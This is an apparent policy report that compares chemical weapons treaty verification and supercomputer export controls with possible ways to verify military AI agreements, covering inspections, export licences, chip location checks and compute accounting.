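A fourth group, "other chemical production facilities", covers plants making large amounts of carbon-based chemicals that are not on any schedule. These plants matter because a versatile one could switch to making more dangerous chemicals. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Other Chemical Production Facilities* lists the thresholds for this group, and its *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* lists those for Schedule 2. Both are parts of the treaty's Verification Annex.

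| Group | Example | Declare above (per year) | Inspect above (per year) | Sites open to inspection, end of 2024 | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, ricin | 100 g in most cases | Every declared site | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 229 | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 374 | 10 |
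| Other production facilities | Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes in all, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 4,441 | 137 |

Companies report to their governments, which send yearly declarations to the OPCW. A plant must report how much of a Schedule 2 chemical it produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, as well as its capacity and what the chemical was for. For the fourth group, it gives only a range for the amount, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes.

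Many declarations arrive late. The OPCW (2026) counted 72 countries that filed their declarations for 2025 by the deadline of 31 March 2026, against 76 the year before. Declarations also conflict. For 2023, members declared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold, and in 567 of them (70 per cent) the exporter's and importer's figures did not match. Most of these mismatches could be innocent, since a shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January is enough to cause one. But because mismatches are so common, an inspector can learn very little from any single one.

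### What routine inspections check

A Schedule 2 plant gets at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection, which can last up to 96 hours. Inspectors check that the plant is not making any Schedule 1 agent, that its output matches its declaration, and that nobody has diverted its Schedule 2 chemicals to a forbidden use. They can follow the pipes from the storage tanks to the reactors, look at control equipment and waste treatment, and consult records.

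The fourth group of plants gets a lighter check, with 120 hours' notice and 24 hours on site. Inspectors aim in particular to confirm that no Schedule 1 chemicals are present, and they see records only if the host agrees that this would help. For Schedule 3 and the fourth group together, a country can receive at most three inspections a year plus a number equal to 5 per cent of its declared sites, up to a total of 20. Under this limit, the biggest chemical industries face the lowest rate of inspection. A country with 100 such sites can receive up to eight inspections a year, or 8 per cent of its sites, while one with 1,000 can receive at most 20, or 2 per cent.

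The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to about 80 during the pandemic and rose to 200 by 2024. India (2025) told the member states' annual conference that only 210 were planned for 2026 and asked for a return to 241 in 2027. At the 2024 rate, the OPCW would take more than 30 years to visit every site in the fourth group once.

Sampling is even rarer. Under the Annex, inspectors at Schedule 2 plants are to take samples to check for undeclared chemicals, but only six of the 200 inspections in 2024 involved sampling. Even if all six were at Schedule 2 plants, inspectors took samples at only one in seven of those they visited.

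None of the 2024 inspections ended with a recorded uncertainty. Eleven raised issues that needed further attention, 108 led to a request for more information in declarations, and three were at plants that turned out not to qualify for inspection. These results are consistent with an honest industry, but also with a few violators at undeclared sites, which routine inspectors do not visit.

### A material balance

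An inspector can check whether a declared plant has diverted any of its chemical by comparing the amount it started with and produced against the amount it shipped and still holds. For example, a plant that makes thiodiglycol for sale and uses none on site might start the year with 40 tonnes in its tanks, produce 500, ship 480 and end with 55, which leaves 5 tonnes unaccounted for.

unexplained amount = opening stock + production − shipments − closing stock

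unexplained amount = 40 + 500 − 480 − 55 = 5 tonnes

The 5-tonne gap is five times the declaration threshold for this chemical, so the inspector has to ask about it. Some of the chemical may have gone into the waste stream or failed quality control, and she can check the records of both. The rest may be measurement error. A production meter accurate to about 1 per cent can easily be out by 5 tonnes on its own, in which case the gap means little. But if the meter is accurate to 0.2 per cent, and the tanks and weighbridge are similarly accurate, the combined error is about 1.5 tonnes and a 5-tonne gap needs another explanation.

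Measuring over many years also makes a steady loss easier to detect. A plant that lost 5 tonnes every year would be short by 50 tonnes after a decade, while the poorer meter's total error would be about 16 tonnes because random errors partly cancel out. A meter that always read slightly high would produce the same shortfall without any cheating, so the inspector would want to recalibrate it before accusing anyone.

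A plant's annual declaration need not include its stocks, so the inspector has to get those figures from records and tanks on site. The balance can also show that 480 tonnes left the plant, but not what the buyers did with them. Tracing the chemical further requires the buyers' declarations, and buyers who handle less than a tonne a year need not make any. The fourth group of plants declares only ranges, so nobody could draw up a balance accurate to 5 tonnes from those declarations.

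### How companies shaped the rules

Companies feared inspections because a visitor who saw the temperatures, catalysts and volumes in a plant could work out its recipe and costs. During the negotiations, which ran through the 1980s to 1992, the American Chemical Manufacturers Association advised the US government on what inspectors could see without learning trade secrets. In 1989, industry representatives from many countries met officials in Canberra and publicly backed a ban on chemical weapons. Several governments also held trial inspections in working plants.

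The rules address the companies' worries. A facility agreement can fix a plant's inspection procedures in advance, and no Schedule 2 plant receives more than two routine visits a year. If other governments ask, the OPCW tells them which Schedule 2 chemicals a plant handles but withholds its quantities and capacity, so inspectors can see these commercially sensitive figures without foreign competitors getting them.

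Three years after the treaty took effect, members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it. American manufacturers lobbied the Senate to ratify it, partly to protect their exports.

The biological treaty fared worse. The United States rejected a proposal for verifying it because of concerns about proprietary information, according to *Governing dual-use technologies*, a comparison of five security agreements (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). This suggests that an inspection plan drawn up without the companies concerned is likely to meet their opposition later. It does not prove that industry support decides how such treaties turn out, since the two cases differed in many other ways.

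AI developers could play a similar part, since they know which records would reveal a customer's activity and which would reveal a model's design. But they have less incentive to help than chemical companies did. By the 1980s few chemical companies earned much from chemical weapons, so a ban cost them little. Leading AI developers already sell models to defence ministries, and could lose a customer if military use were limited.

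### Managed access and challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover only declared sites. Any member can also request a challenge inspection of a site it suspects on another member's territory. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies describes this right as a complement to routine inspections because it extends to undeclared facilities. The government concerned cannot refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

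Inspectors with a right to go anywhere can enter military bases and weapons laboratories that hold secrets unrelated to chemistry. Managed access addresses this problem by letting the host shield those secrets as long as it still answers the inspectors' question. Defence ministries did as much as companies to shape this approach, which British officials tested at military sites in the late 1980s.

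Part X of the Verification Annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets out the procedure for challenge inspections. The host country learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. After they land, it has 12 hours to begin recording vehicles that leave the site and 108 hours to let the inspectors in. In the meantime, the two sides can negotiate the site's perimeter.

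Once the team is inside, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, so that the results do not reveal what else the plant makes. It may also offer random selective access, in which the inspectors choose a given number of buildings and see only those. The host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is innocent, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway.

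This is a sensible bargain, but no government had requested a challenge inspection by the end of 2024. One likely reason is that an inspection that found nothing would damage the credibility of the government that requested it and help clear the government it suspected.

### Chlorine in Syria

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and agreed to give up its chemical weapons. From the following spring, reports mounted that helicopters were dropping chlorine on opposition-held towns. The deadliest of these attacks hit Douma on 7 April 2018. OPCW investigators later concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on apartment buildings, and that the gas had killed 43 people whom the investigators could name.

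The general purpose criterion covered these attacks. Chlorine disinfects drinking water and is used to make plastics, and Syria could legally keep it for such purposes. Once someone loaded it into a cylinder to poison people, it was a chemical weapon under Article II, and dropping the cylinder violated the Convention's ban on using chemical weapons.

The routine verification system did not cover chlorine. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, and chlorine plants do not fall into the fourth group, which covers producers of "discrete organic chemicals". FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines these as compounds of carbon, which chlorine does not contain. Syria therefore had no duty under these rules to declare its chlorine plants, and the OPCW had no routine right to inspect them.

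Adding chlorine to a schedule would formally close this gap, but it would create a great many declarations and catch little. A material balance is useful when a weapon needs a large share of the supply, and chlorine weapons needed a tiny share. If a country consumes 10,000 tonnes a year and its accounts are accurate to 1 per cent, they could be wrong by 100 tonnes, so a missing cylinder or two would go unnoticed.

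Investigators established the violations slowly and after the event, from interviews, samples and the remains of munitions. In January 2026, more than nine years after the attack, the OPCW published its finding that a helicopter under Syrian air force control had dropped at least one yellow pressurised cylinder on Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people. The Assad government had refused to let the investigators in throughout 2024, and they gained access only after it fell that December. Two reports from 2024, on three other alleged attacks, found too little evidence to say whether anyone had used chemicals as weapons.

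Member states voted in 2018 to add the team that names perpetrators, but only for Syria. Addressing allegations from Sudan's civil war in March 2026, the Director-General told the Executive Council that his staff have no authority to act on their own initiative. The penalty for Syria was also modest. Members suspended its voting rights in 2021, and Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reported their return this July.

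In Syria, the system also failed to fully track scheduled chemicals, the ones it was built to track, as well as chlorine. Investigators have raised 26 issues about the weapons programme Syria declared and had resolved only seven by March 2026. Over 100 locations may have had some part in that programme. Syria amended its declaration 20 times, adding a production plant and activities involving six chemical warfare agents.

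Wasil and colleagues conclude that strong inspection powers have been vital to the OPCW. That is fair for the stockpiles that governments declared and destroyed. In Syria, however, the OPCW already had the power to inspect on suspicion, but no member asked it to do so.

### A purpose test for AI

An AI agreement could adopt the general purpose criterion almost word for word. If it banned systems that choose human targets without a person's approval, it could treat any system capable of this as prohibited unless its owner intended it for another purpose and its type and scale fitted that purpose. The rule would still apply to new models, just as the chemical rule covered epibatidine.

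The Convention's test of intention also applies to AI models, but its test of type and quantity is much less useful for them. Fifty tonnes of sarin has no permitted purpose, whereas a general-purpose model in a defence ministry has dozens. Holding ten copies of the model is no more suspicious than holding one. Type is more informative for the software around the model. Software that passes a model's answers straight to a weapon has few innocent uses, so a list like Schedule 1 could include it.

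The chemical treaty's limit is also clearer because it bans poisoning as a method of warfare altogether. An army's only lawful reasons to keep nerve agents are therefore protective, and these require only small amounts. Governments show no sign of giving up AI in warfare altogether, so a model put to a forbidden use would also have permitted military uses, perhaps by the same officer on the same machine.

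How much a military depends on a technology affects how much an inspection would disclose. Vaynman and Volpe classify chemical technology as niche, which is surprising for an industry with more than 5,500 declarable facilities. The classification makes more sense if it reflects how little modern armies depend on chemical weapons. An inspector at a chemical plant may learn trade secrets, but she learns little about how the country would fight. AI is already much more integrated into military operations than chemical weapons are.

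### Declarations and managed access for AI

A government could declare its large data centres, the models they run and the military customers they serve. Thresholds are harder to adapt to AI, because the chemical thresholds assume that a serious weapons programme needs tonnes of material and a plant to make it. A useful military model can run on a few machines, and a threshold low enough to include them would also include universities and ordinary offices.

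Even a false declaration is useful evidence, because it is easier to prove than a forbidden intention. The OPCW reported for years that Syria's declaration was incomplete, citing its gaps and contradictions, without having to show what each undeclared item was for. A government that left a military data centre out of its declaration would run the same risk, because finding the building would be enough to show that the declaration was false.

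Managed access could in principle work for AI inspections, but it needs some redesign. Under the chemical rules, the host may cover its computers and log them off because the weapon is unlikely to be there, whereas in an AI inspection the computers are the evidence. The host would need to protect the contents of most requests to the model while letting inspectors check some requests.

Random selective access is one way to do this. Suppose the host divides a month of request logs into 1,000 blocks, and 50 of them contain forbidden work. An inspector who opens 60 blocks at random has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 50, and the other 940 blocks stay closed. However, this depends on the logs being complete. An inspector choosing among buildings can count them from the perimeter, but she has no similar way to count requests that the host never logged.

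Challenge inspections would lose the most effectiveness if applied to AI models instead of chemicals. The inspected country can have five days between learning the location and giving inspectors access. Chemical residues can survive a cleanup attempt, and samples that the OPCW took in Syria in November 2025 still showed signs of nerve agents. But a country could delete a model and its logs in minutes. The exit rules would not help, because they cover vehicles but exempt people leaving on foot, who could carry a copy of the model's weights in a pocket. Challenge inspections for AI would need a record that the inspected country could not alter, made before anyone requested an inspection.

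### Why weights do not balance

The material balance works because the same thiodiglycol cannot be in two places at once. If 5 tonnes have gone to a weapons plant, they are missing from the legal stock, and the inspector can ask about the gap. Model weights can be copied, and running the model does not use them up. A data centre could begin the year with one copy of a model, send three copies to an army and still end the year with one, so its opening and closing stocks would match.

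Converting a dual-use chemical to military use also takes time. Turning thiodiglycol into mustard gas requires another reaction, with equipment and waste that an inspector might notice. A user can switch an AI model from civilian to military work with only a new instruction, and can switch it back before an inspector arrives.

One reply is that inspectors should count computing time instead of weights. This would help to a point, because computing time is scarce in a way that weights are not. An hour of a chip's time can be used only once, so an inspector could in principle compare the hours available with the hours the owner declares and ask about any difference.

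Accounting for computing hours does not reveal their purpose the way accounting for tonnes of a chemical can. Someone who diverts thiodiglycol has to explain the missing tonnes, but someone who runs forbidden requests can record the hours as permitted use, and the totals will still match. Asking a trained model to pick out targets from a week of drone reports might also take very little computing, and in a busy data centre those hours would be as hard to find as one cylinder of chlorine in a national supply.

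## Export controls on supercomputers, AI chips and model weights

Governments have tried before to control how buyers use computers. From the 1980s, the United States restricted exports of its fastest computers because a machine that could forecast the weather could also help design a nuclear weapon. It allowed some sales on condition that the buyer did only peaceful work, and American officials had to check whether the buyer complied. They had only the machine, its records and the buyer's word to go on, whereas chemical inspectors can take samples.

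The main tool of export controls was the export licence, a government's permission for a particular sale, often with conditions attached. Unlike a treaty, a licence lets the seller's government set the terms, and a buyer who dislikes them must bargain or do without.

### Limits based on speed

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two countries that made supercomputers, agreed on safeguards for selling them elsewhere. Johnston (1998) judges in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* that this system worked until the mid-to-late 1980s. The machines were large, few in number and heavily dependent on the manufacturer's help, so it was hard to acquire or use one in secret. That changed as ordinary processors grew faster and engineers learned to link many of them.

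American regulations ranked computers by millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a measure of raw speed that didn't show how well a machine would run a particular program. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes the system that began in January 1996, which sorted countries into four tiers. Countries in the first tier, including Japan and those of Western Europe, could buy freely, while those in the fourth, including Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

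The third tier contained 50 countries, including Russia, China and India. Sellers needed a licence to export a computer above 7,000 MTOPS to any buyer in those countries. For computers between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, they needed one only if the buyer was military or had links to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, and the seller had to decide whether the buyer was one of these.

| Selected rules for tier 3 | Licence needed above, civilian buyer | Licence needed above, military buyer |
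|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 2,000 MTOPS |
| Announced July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | 6,500 MTOPS |
| October 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | 28,000 MTOPS |

In less than five years, the limit rose fourfold for civilian buyers and fourteenfold for military buyers. The last change, in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), also removed the distinction between the two. The bureau said it made the revision because computers kept improving.

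The 1996 export limits on computer speed relied on a Stanford study, which concluded that the government could no longer control computers below certain speeds. GAO found that the study offered no empirical evidence for this, and officials could not explain why they had chosen a limit of 2,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) for military buyers.

A computer's speed was also an imprecise measure of how much it could help a nuclear weapons programme. A 1998 US Department of Energy study, summarised by GAO, found that a fast computer's value depended on how much test data the programme had. China stood to gain most, especially if a treaty banned nuclear tests. A country designing its first simple bomb could manage with personal computers.

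Buyers could also raise a computer's speed after delivery. Johnston cites reports that China had bought machines rated at about 1,900 MTOPS, just under the limit, and added circuit boards to take them well over it. GAO asked government agencies about such upgrades and received no evidence that any country of concern had made them illegally, though nobody was searching thoroughly. By 2006 the government had abandoned MTOPS. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old measure could not properly distinguish between systems built from cheap, common processors and specialised machines that mattered more to national security.

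### A Cray for the monsoon

India wanted a US supercomputer to forecast the monsoon, but US officials worried that India might use it for weapons or that the technology would reach the Soviet Union. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported in December 1986 that the two governments had reached a tentative deal after a year of deadlock. The US had reportedly dropped its demands for American operators and surprise inspections, which India had objected to as infringements of its sovereignty.

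The United States and India signed the sale agreement in October 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. That November, a minister told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, that Washington would release the Cray X-MP/14 but not the larger X-MP/24, which used identical processors. The sale therefore limited both the computer's capability and its use.

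The Cray went to a weather forecasting centre in New Delhi. Martin and Raghuram report in *Fray over Cray* that it was under direct American security until 1994 and that the United States barred its use for space and nuclear research. There is some evidence that the restrictions had an effect. In a 1993 Washington Post article, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021), Stuart Auerbach cited Indian press reports that engineers working on a combat aircraft and on surface-to-surface missiles had asked to use the Cray for urgent calculations and been turned away.

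Cray's officials cited this story as proof that safeguards worked, though they had a commercial interest in saying so. It is still unusually good evidence that outsiders could not easily get onto the machine, because the complaint came from the people the rule was meant to stop. It is much weaker evidence about what the people with accounts were running.

Hong Kong's weather service accepted similar terms. Tech Monitor reported that its Cray sat behind a glazed wall under 24-hour camera surveillance, and that only a handful of officers with security clearance could use it. Even a senior forecaster was banned from touching it.

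American officials later standardised such conditions in a document that the buyer had to sign. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* gives a version from after 2006. It forbids using the computer for nuclear explosives, for missiles that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, or for plants that make chemical or biological weapons. It also requires the following:

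- The computer must restrict access to approved users and record what they do. The buyer keeps the records for at least two years.
- The buyer's security staff must inspect programs where necessary and remove any that break the licence conditions.
- Nobody may upgrade the machine or use it remotely without American permission.
- American officials may visit at short notice to analyse the programs, check the logs and review the list of users.

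This plan went further towards checking how a computer was used than anything else in the export system. A weather model and a warhead simulation are different programs, so an expert who could read the files had a reasonable chance of telling them apart. But the bureau normally asked commercial buyers only for a signed promise, and the government made little use of its stronger rights. Commerce Department officials told GAO in 1998 that they might have reviewed computer logs in the past but no longer did. They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. They said the exporter was ultimately responsible for checking that buyers kept to the plans.

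### Four computers for Chelyabinsk-70

The system's most public failure was a 1996 sale to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The California company Silicon Graphics sold four computers to the All-Russian Scientific Research Institute for Technical Physics, better known as Chelyabinsk-70.

Press reports put the machines' capability at about 4,500 MTOPS, in the range where the need for a licence depended entirely on the buyer. A Russian civilian institute could have bought them without one. According to Silicon Graphics (1997), the buyer said it would model radioactive pollution of water, the Earth's atmosphere and the safety of nuclear power plants. The company concluded that it needed no licence and shipped the computers.

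Silicon Graphics could have found out who the buyer was. A 1995 Commerce Department guide to Russian defence businesses listed the laboratory's product line as the "development of nuclear weapons" and its civilian products as "N\A", according to testimony in the Wisconsin Project's *Selling US Supercomputers*. The laboratory's website also mentioned its work on nuclear explosives. The company's chief executive, Edward McCracken, admitted to serious errors of judgement and said his people had been naive.

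The sale came to light because Russia's minister of atomic energy, Viktor Mikhailov, announced it in February 1997, not because an inspector discovered it. He boasted that the computers were ten times faster than any Russia had had before. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned for tighter controls, told Congress that Americans would probably still not know about the sale if Mikhailov had not boasted about it. GAO later calculated that the laboratory could link the machines into a cluster of 9,000 MTOPS, or possibly 14,000.

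Silicon Graphics paid $1 million in criminal fines and $182,000 in civil penalties, which also covered some other illegal exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998) records that IBM's subsidiary for Eastern Europe and Asia had already paid a larger criminal fine for illegally sending computers to another Russian weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16.

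The offence in both cases was exporting to a weapons laboratory without a licence. Prosecutors did not need to prove that anyone had simulated a warhead, so it did not matter that the physicists at Chelyabinsk-70 may well have modelled some pollution too. That makes a rule about the end user much easier to enforce than a rule about end use. But it also treats civilian work at a weapons laboratory as suspect and misses military work at a university.

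### Visits after delivery

Congress responded with a provision in the defence act for fiscal year 1998, signed in November 1997. Sellers had to notify the government before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and officials had ten days to object. The Commerce Department also had to visit every such computer after delivery.

The notices produced useful information. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) counted 938 of them in just over a year. Officials objected to 101 proposed sales, mostly because they suspected military or weapons links, and the sellers then had to apply for licences. The government approved 16 applications, denied six and returned 79 without a decision, which also blocked the sales. Nine of the objections concerned buyers who had previously received such computers without a licence. Four of those buyers were in India, which was under American sanctions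 for its nuclear tests of May 1998. Another four were in China, where officials feared that universities and telecommunications firms would pass the computers to military or weapons programmes.

The visits were less successful. In the law's first year, officials completed visits to only 104 of 390 computers. Commerce's guidelines sensibly told them to record the serial number, look for upgrades, find out who had remote access, and judge whether the use matched the stated purpose and whether security seemed too strict for a commercial site.

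| Destination | Computers exported | Visits completed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| Other countries | 55 | 20 |
| **Total** | **390** | **104** |

China received nearly half the exports, but almost none of the visits took place there. It did not allow visits to computers shipped before June 1998, when it reached an arrangement with the United States. Another 82 computers shipped later fell outside the arrangement because their sellers had not obtained a Chinese government certificate, which American rules did not yet require.

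All 104 completed visits were favourable, meaning that officials saw the computer and found nothing that contradicted the terms of the sale. The clearest success came from a further check, still open when GAO reported, which found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

GAO concluded in 1998 that the visits as traditionally conducted showed where a computer was but not how its owner used it. Scientists at the Department of Energy's laboratories told GAO that it was easy to hide how a computer was used, and that the visiting officials, who had no special training in computers, could not detect this. An expert could detect it by examining data inside the machine, but that would be costly and intrusive.

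Suppose a country buys 100 computers for its universities. Ten end up in a weapons laboratory, and another ten stay at their universities but run weapons calculations at night. Officials visit all 100 addresses, find ten machines missing and pass the other 90, so 11 per cent of the computers that pass are doing forbidden work. The visits are excellent evidence about diversion but no evidence about misuse on site (a likelihood ratio of 1), because a misused computer looks the same to a visitor as one used only for permitted work.

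GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) found the same problems with dual-use goods in general. Between 2000 and 2002, the Commerce Department approved 7,680 licences for countries of concern and checked 428 of them. Officials gave 62 favourable ratings without anyone seeing the item. In one case, they went to see thermal cameras at a Russian company, found that all but one were out with salespeople, and accepted the company's account. Only five of the 25 foreign companies GAO contacted had a copy of the conditions they were supposed to obey.

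Some of this was poor administration that better training could fix. In February 2003 the department sent engineers to China to check chipmaking tools after a day of training on them. The engineers examined the tools and determined that the company had complied. The tools' licence could set limits that engineers can check, such as how fine a chip's circuits may be, but a condition against military use gives them much less to examine.

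### Who has an AI chip, where it is and what it computes

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 briefing from the Centre for Future Generations, describes how later versions of the rules covered more countries, mainly to stop chips reaching China through them. Washington has revised the details since then. Under any version, evidence about who has a chip, where it is or what it computes may reveal nothing about the other two.

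Screening buyers to control who has the chips works better for large orders than for small ones, since a few chips are no sign of a military programme. The Centre for Future Generations mentions American universities with 100 to 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then among the most sought after, for ordinary research. Screening also misses customers who rent computing time from cloud companies, so an army that could not buy chips might rent them from a company that could.

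A chip that reported its own location would allow continuous checks without sending a diplomat to inspect it after shipment. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most about 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Someone trying to cheat can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer without copying or moving the part that signs.

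This would have caught the distributor's two computers and would make smuggling considerably harder, but it would not show who was using the chip. A customer on another continent can use a chip in a permitted data centre, and the chip will still pass every location check. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations thought an effective system would have to verify a chip's location, user and purpose throughout its life. It noted that chips did not yet have the necessary mechanisms, which would take substantial money and time to develop.

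| Check | Who has it | Where it is | What it computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening the buyer | Yes, if the buyer is honest about its identity | Only the planned destination | Only the stated purpose |
| Visit after delivery | Partly | Yes, on the day | Rarely |
| Location check in the chip | No | Yes, repeatedly | No |
| Reading logs and programs | Yes, for users with accounts | No | Sometimes |

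Only the last check provides direct evidence about computation. American regulations still include it for traditional supercomputers. The rules in force in August 2026, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, require security safeguards for exported high-performance computers to ensure peaceful use. Governments could require similar safeguards for chips in a data centre abroad, with approved users, permanent logs and a right to inspect.

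But the plan depends on a distinction between running a program and entering data into one, which general-purpose models have largely erased. It restricts "computational access", which it defines as the ability to "create, load, or execute a program". Someone who merely enters data into an approved program, such as a bank clerk recording a payment, does not have computational access. This made sense when each job needed its own program, but a shared model is one program that can do thousands of jobs. Under this definition, an officer who asks an approved model to plan an air strike does not have computational access either.

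Program inspection has the same difficulty. The security staff in New Delhi could in principle have found a missile program on the Cray and deleted it, but staff at a data centre that runs a shared model would have to read customers' requests to find military use.

### When weights count as an export

Export law can also apply to models directly. In a 2026 paper for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Kolja Brockmann explains how. Governments keep lists of military and dual-use goods that need a licence, many of them based on the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which some 40 countries coordinate their controls. Model weights are not goods, but they may count as software or as technology, which the lists also cover. An exporter would have to work through roughly these steps:

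1. **Software.** A licence is needed if a list names the software, or if someone has "specially designed or modified" it to develop, produce or use a listed item.
2. **Technology.** This means specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and could conceivably include a trained model. Controls apply only if the information is required for a listed item to reach the performance or functions that put it on the list.
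3. **Public availability.** Software and information in the public domain are usually exempt, as is basic scientific research.
4. **Catch-all rules.** An unlisted item may still need a licence because of its destination or purpose. This applies if it is going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme or to a missile programme that supports one. It also applies if the item has a military end use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo.

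A guided-missile model that a company has trained on labelled pictures of tanks would probably need a licence at the first step. Brockmann suggests that training data can reveal intent, because people have to choose and label it for a purpose. He notes that arms manufacturers often collect or commission their own data, which makes such cases easier to decide.

The first two steps would probably not catch a general-purpose model, because its developer did not design it for any listed weapon and no listed weapon requires it. If the developer has published the weights, the third step usually exempts them as well. This exemption is deliberate, because export law was never meant to license textbooks or ordinary shop software, but it also covers many of the models that an army could most easily obtain.

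Of the export controls, catch-all rules come closest to the general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention because they depend on what the item is for. Under the American version, which dates from 1990, an exporter must apply for a licence when the Commerce Department informs it that a buyer may be working on weapons of mass destruction. The rule is useful only when somebody already knows the purpose, because it provides no way to discover it.

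The military part of the catch-all is also narrow. Neither China nor the United States is under a United Nations arms embargo, so the common standard would not cover a sale to either country's armed forces, although national laws may be stricter. Brockmann recommends that governments extend their military end-use rules to more high-risk buyers and state which uses of AI should trigger controls, such as fully autonomous weapons. Governments have no agreed list of military uses that are too dangerous to supply, so an exporter cannot look up whether, for example, helping a headquarters choose targets is one of them.

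Export controls are harder to enforce for weights than for computers. Officials can inspect a shipment of computers or ask for a serial number, but weights leave a country as a file transfer, which Brockmann says governments can investigate only with methods such as specialised audits and digital forensics. Some companies and researchers may not realise that they are exporters. Rules on transfers are also poorly suited to foreign customers who use a model over the internet, because the weights never leave the developer's computers.

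### Are end-use controls worth having?

The best argument for end-use controls is that they make forbidden work slower and more expensive even when they do not stop it. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994) defended them on this ground. India's experience provides some support for the argument. India ordered a second Cray for a science institute in Bangalore, but withdrew in December 1992 after Washington had spent two years arguing about safeguards. It put $10 million, the price of the Cray, into building its own supercomputer, Param.

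Critics saw this as a complete defeat for the policy. Cray lost the sale and could not find another buyer. India acquired computers that it could use for nuclear work without anyone's permission, and sold some abroad. The newest Param was, in theory, 28 times as powerful as the Cray India had ordered.

American officials put the speed of India's Param supercomputer in 1998 at about 2,000 MTOPS, but they had not been allowed to test it. An engineer who had moved the weather centre's forecasting program onto a Param said its results were inexact and the machine was unstable, though by then he worked for Silicon Graphics, which had bought Cray. A stronger sign that Indian machines fell short is that India's main nuclear research centre, which had built its own supercomputer, was still planning in 1996 to buy a Cray for high-speed jobs. The controls probably delayed India's weapons scientists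 somewhat, but they also gave India a reason to build an industry that would make later controls less effective.

Export controls have a second benefit, which is that they create records and penalties. A false statement on a licence application can be an offence even if nobody learns what the computer was used for. A seller that has paid a large fine has a reason to check its future customers. From 1996, sellers had to report their unlicensed exports every quarter, though GAO found the reports incomplete. The notices introduced in 1998 let officials see sales to tier 3 countries before the computers shipped.

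The penalties fell mainly on American sellers, however, because foreign buyers were beyond the reach of US enforcement. A buyer that failed a visit was usually, at most, put on a confidential watch list, and it could still get another licence. In 2004 Commerce Department officials told GAO that none of their closed enforcement cases had begun with a post-shipment visit.

The system also depends on the buyer wanting something that only the seller's government can release. When Cray and its Japanese competitors had almost no rivals, Washington could demand cameras, logs and a say in who used the machine, though India still negotiated its way out of some of these conditions. The United States has some of that leverage over chips today, as long as other countries cannot make equally good ones. It has far less over models, because China trains its own and publishes the weights of some of the best.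 China therefore does not need an American licence to give its army a capable model, and has no reason to accept American inspectors in exchange for one.

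## Accounting for the computing in a shared data centre

Compute accounting compares the work a set of chips could have done with the work their owner declares, much as a material balance does for a chemical plant. Two rivals could agree to check each other's data centres this way on equal terms because, unlike an export licence, the method does not depend on one side having something to sell.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mainly at the research organisation RAND, contains the most detailed plan. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 18 experts in fields such as chip design, computer security and international relations. The plan covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. This keeps inspectors out of universities and small firms, but it also leaves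 out small military systems.

Computing is counted because the other ingredients of AI are harder to track. Data and algorithms take up very little space, and electricity has many other uses, but AI chips are specialised and bulky in large numbers. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips.

### Declared and undeclared work

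Under the plan, the owner of a large data centre declares its chips and what they have been used for, including the models, training data and user requests.

One part of accounting for the computing is checking the work that the owner declares. The inspector has to confirm both that the chips did this work and that the agreement allows it. An owner may invent a training run to hide other work, or may truthfully declare something that violates the agreement, such as putting a model into service without a required approval.

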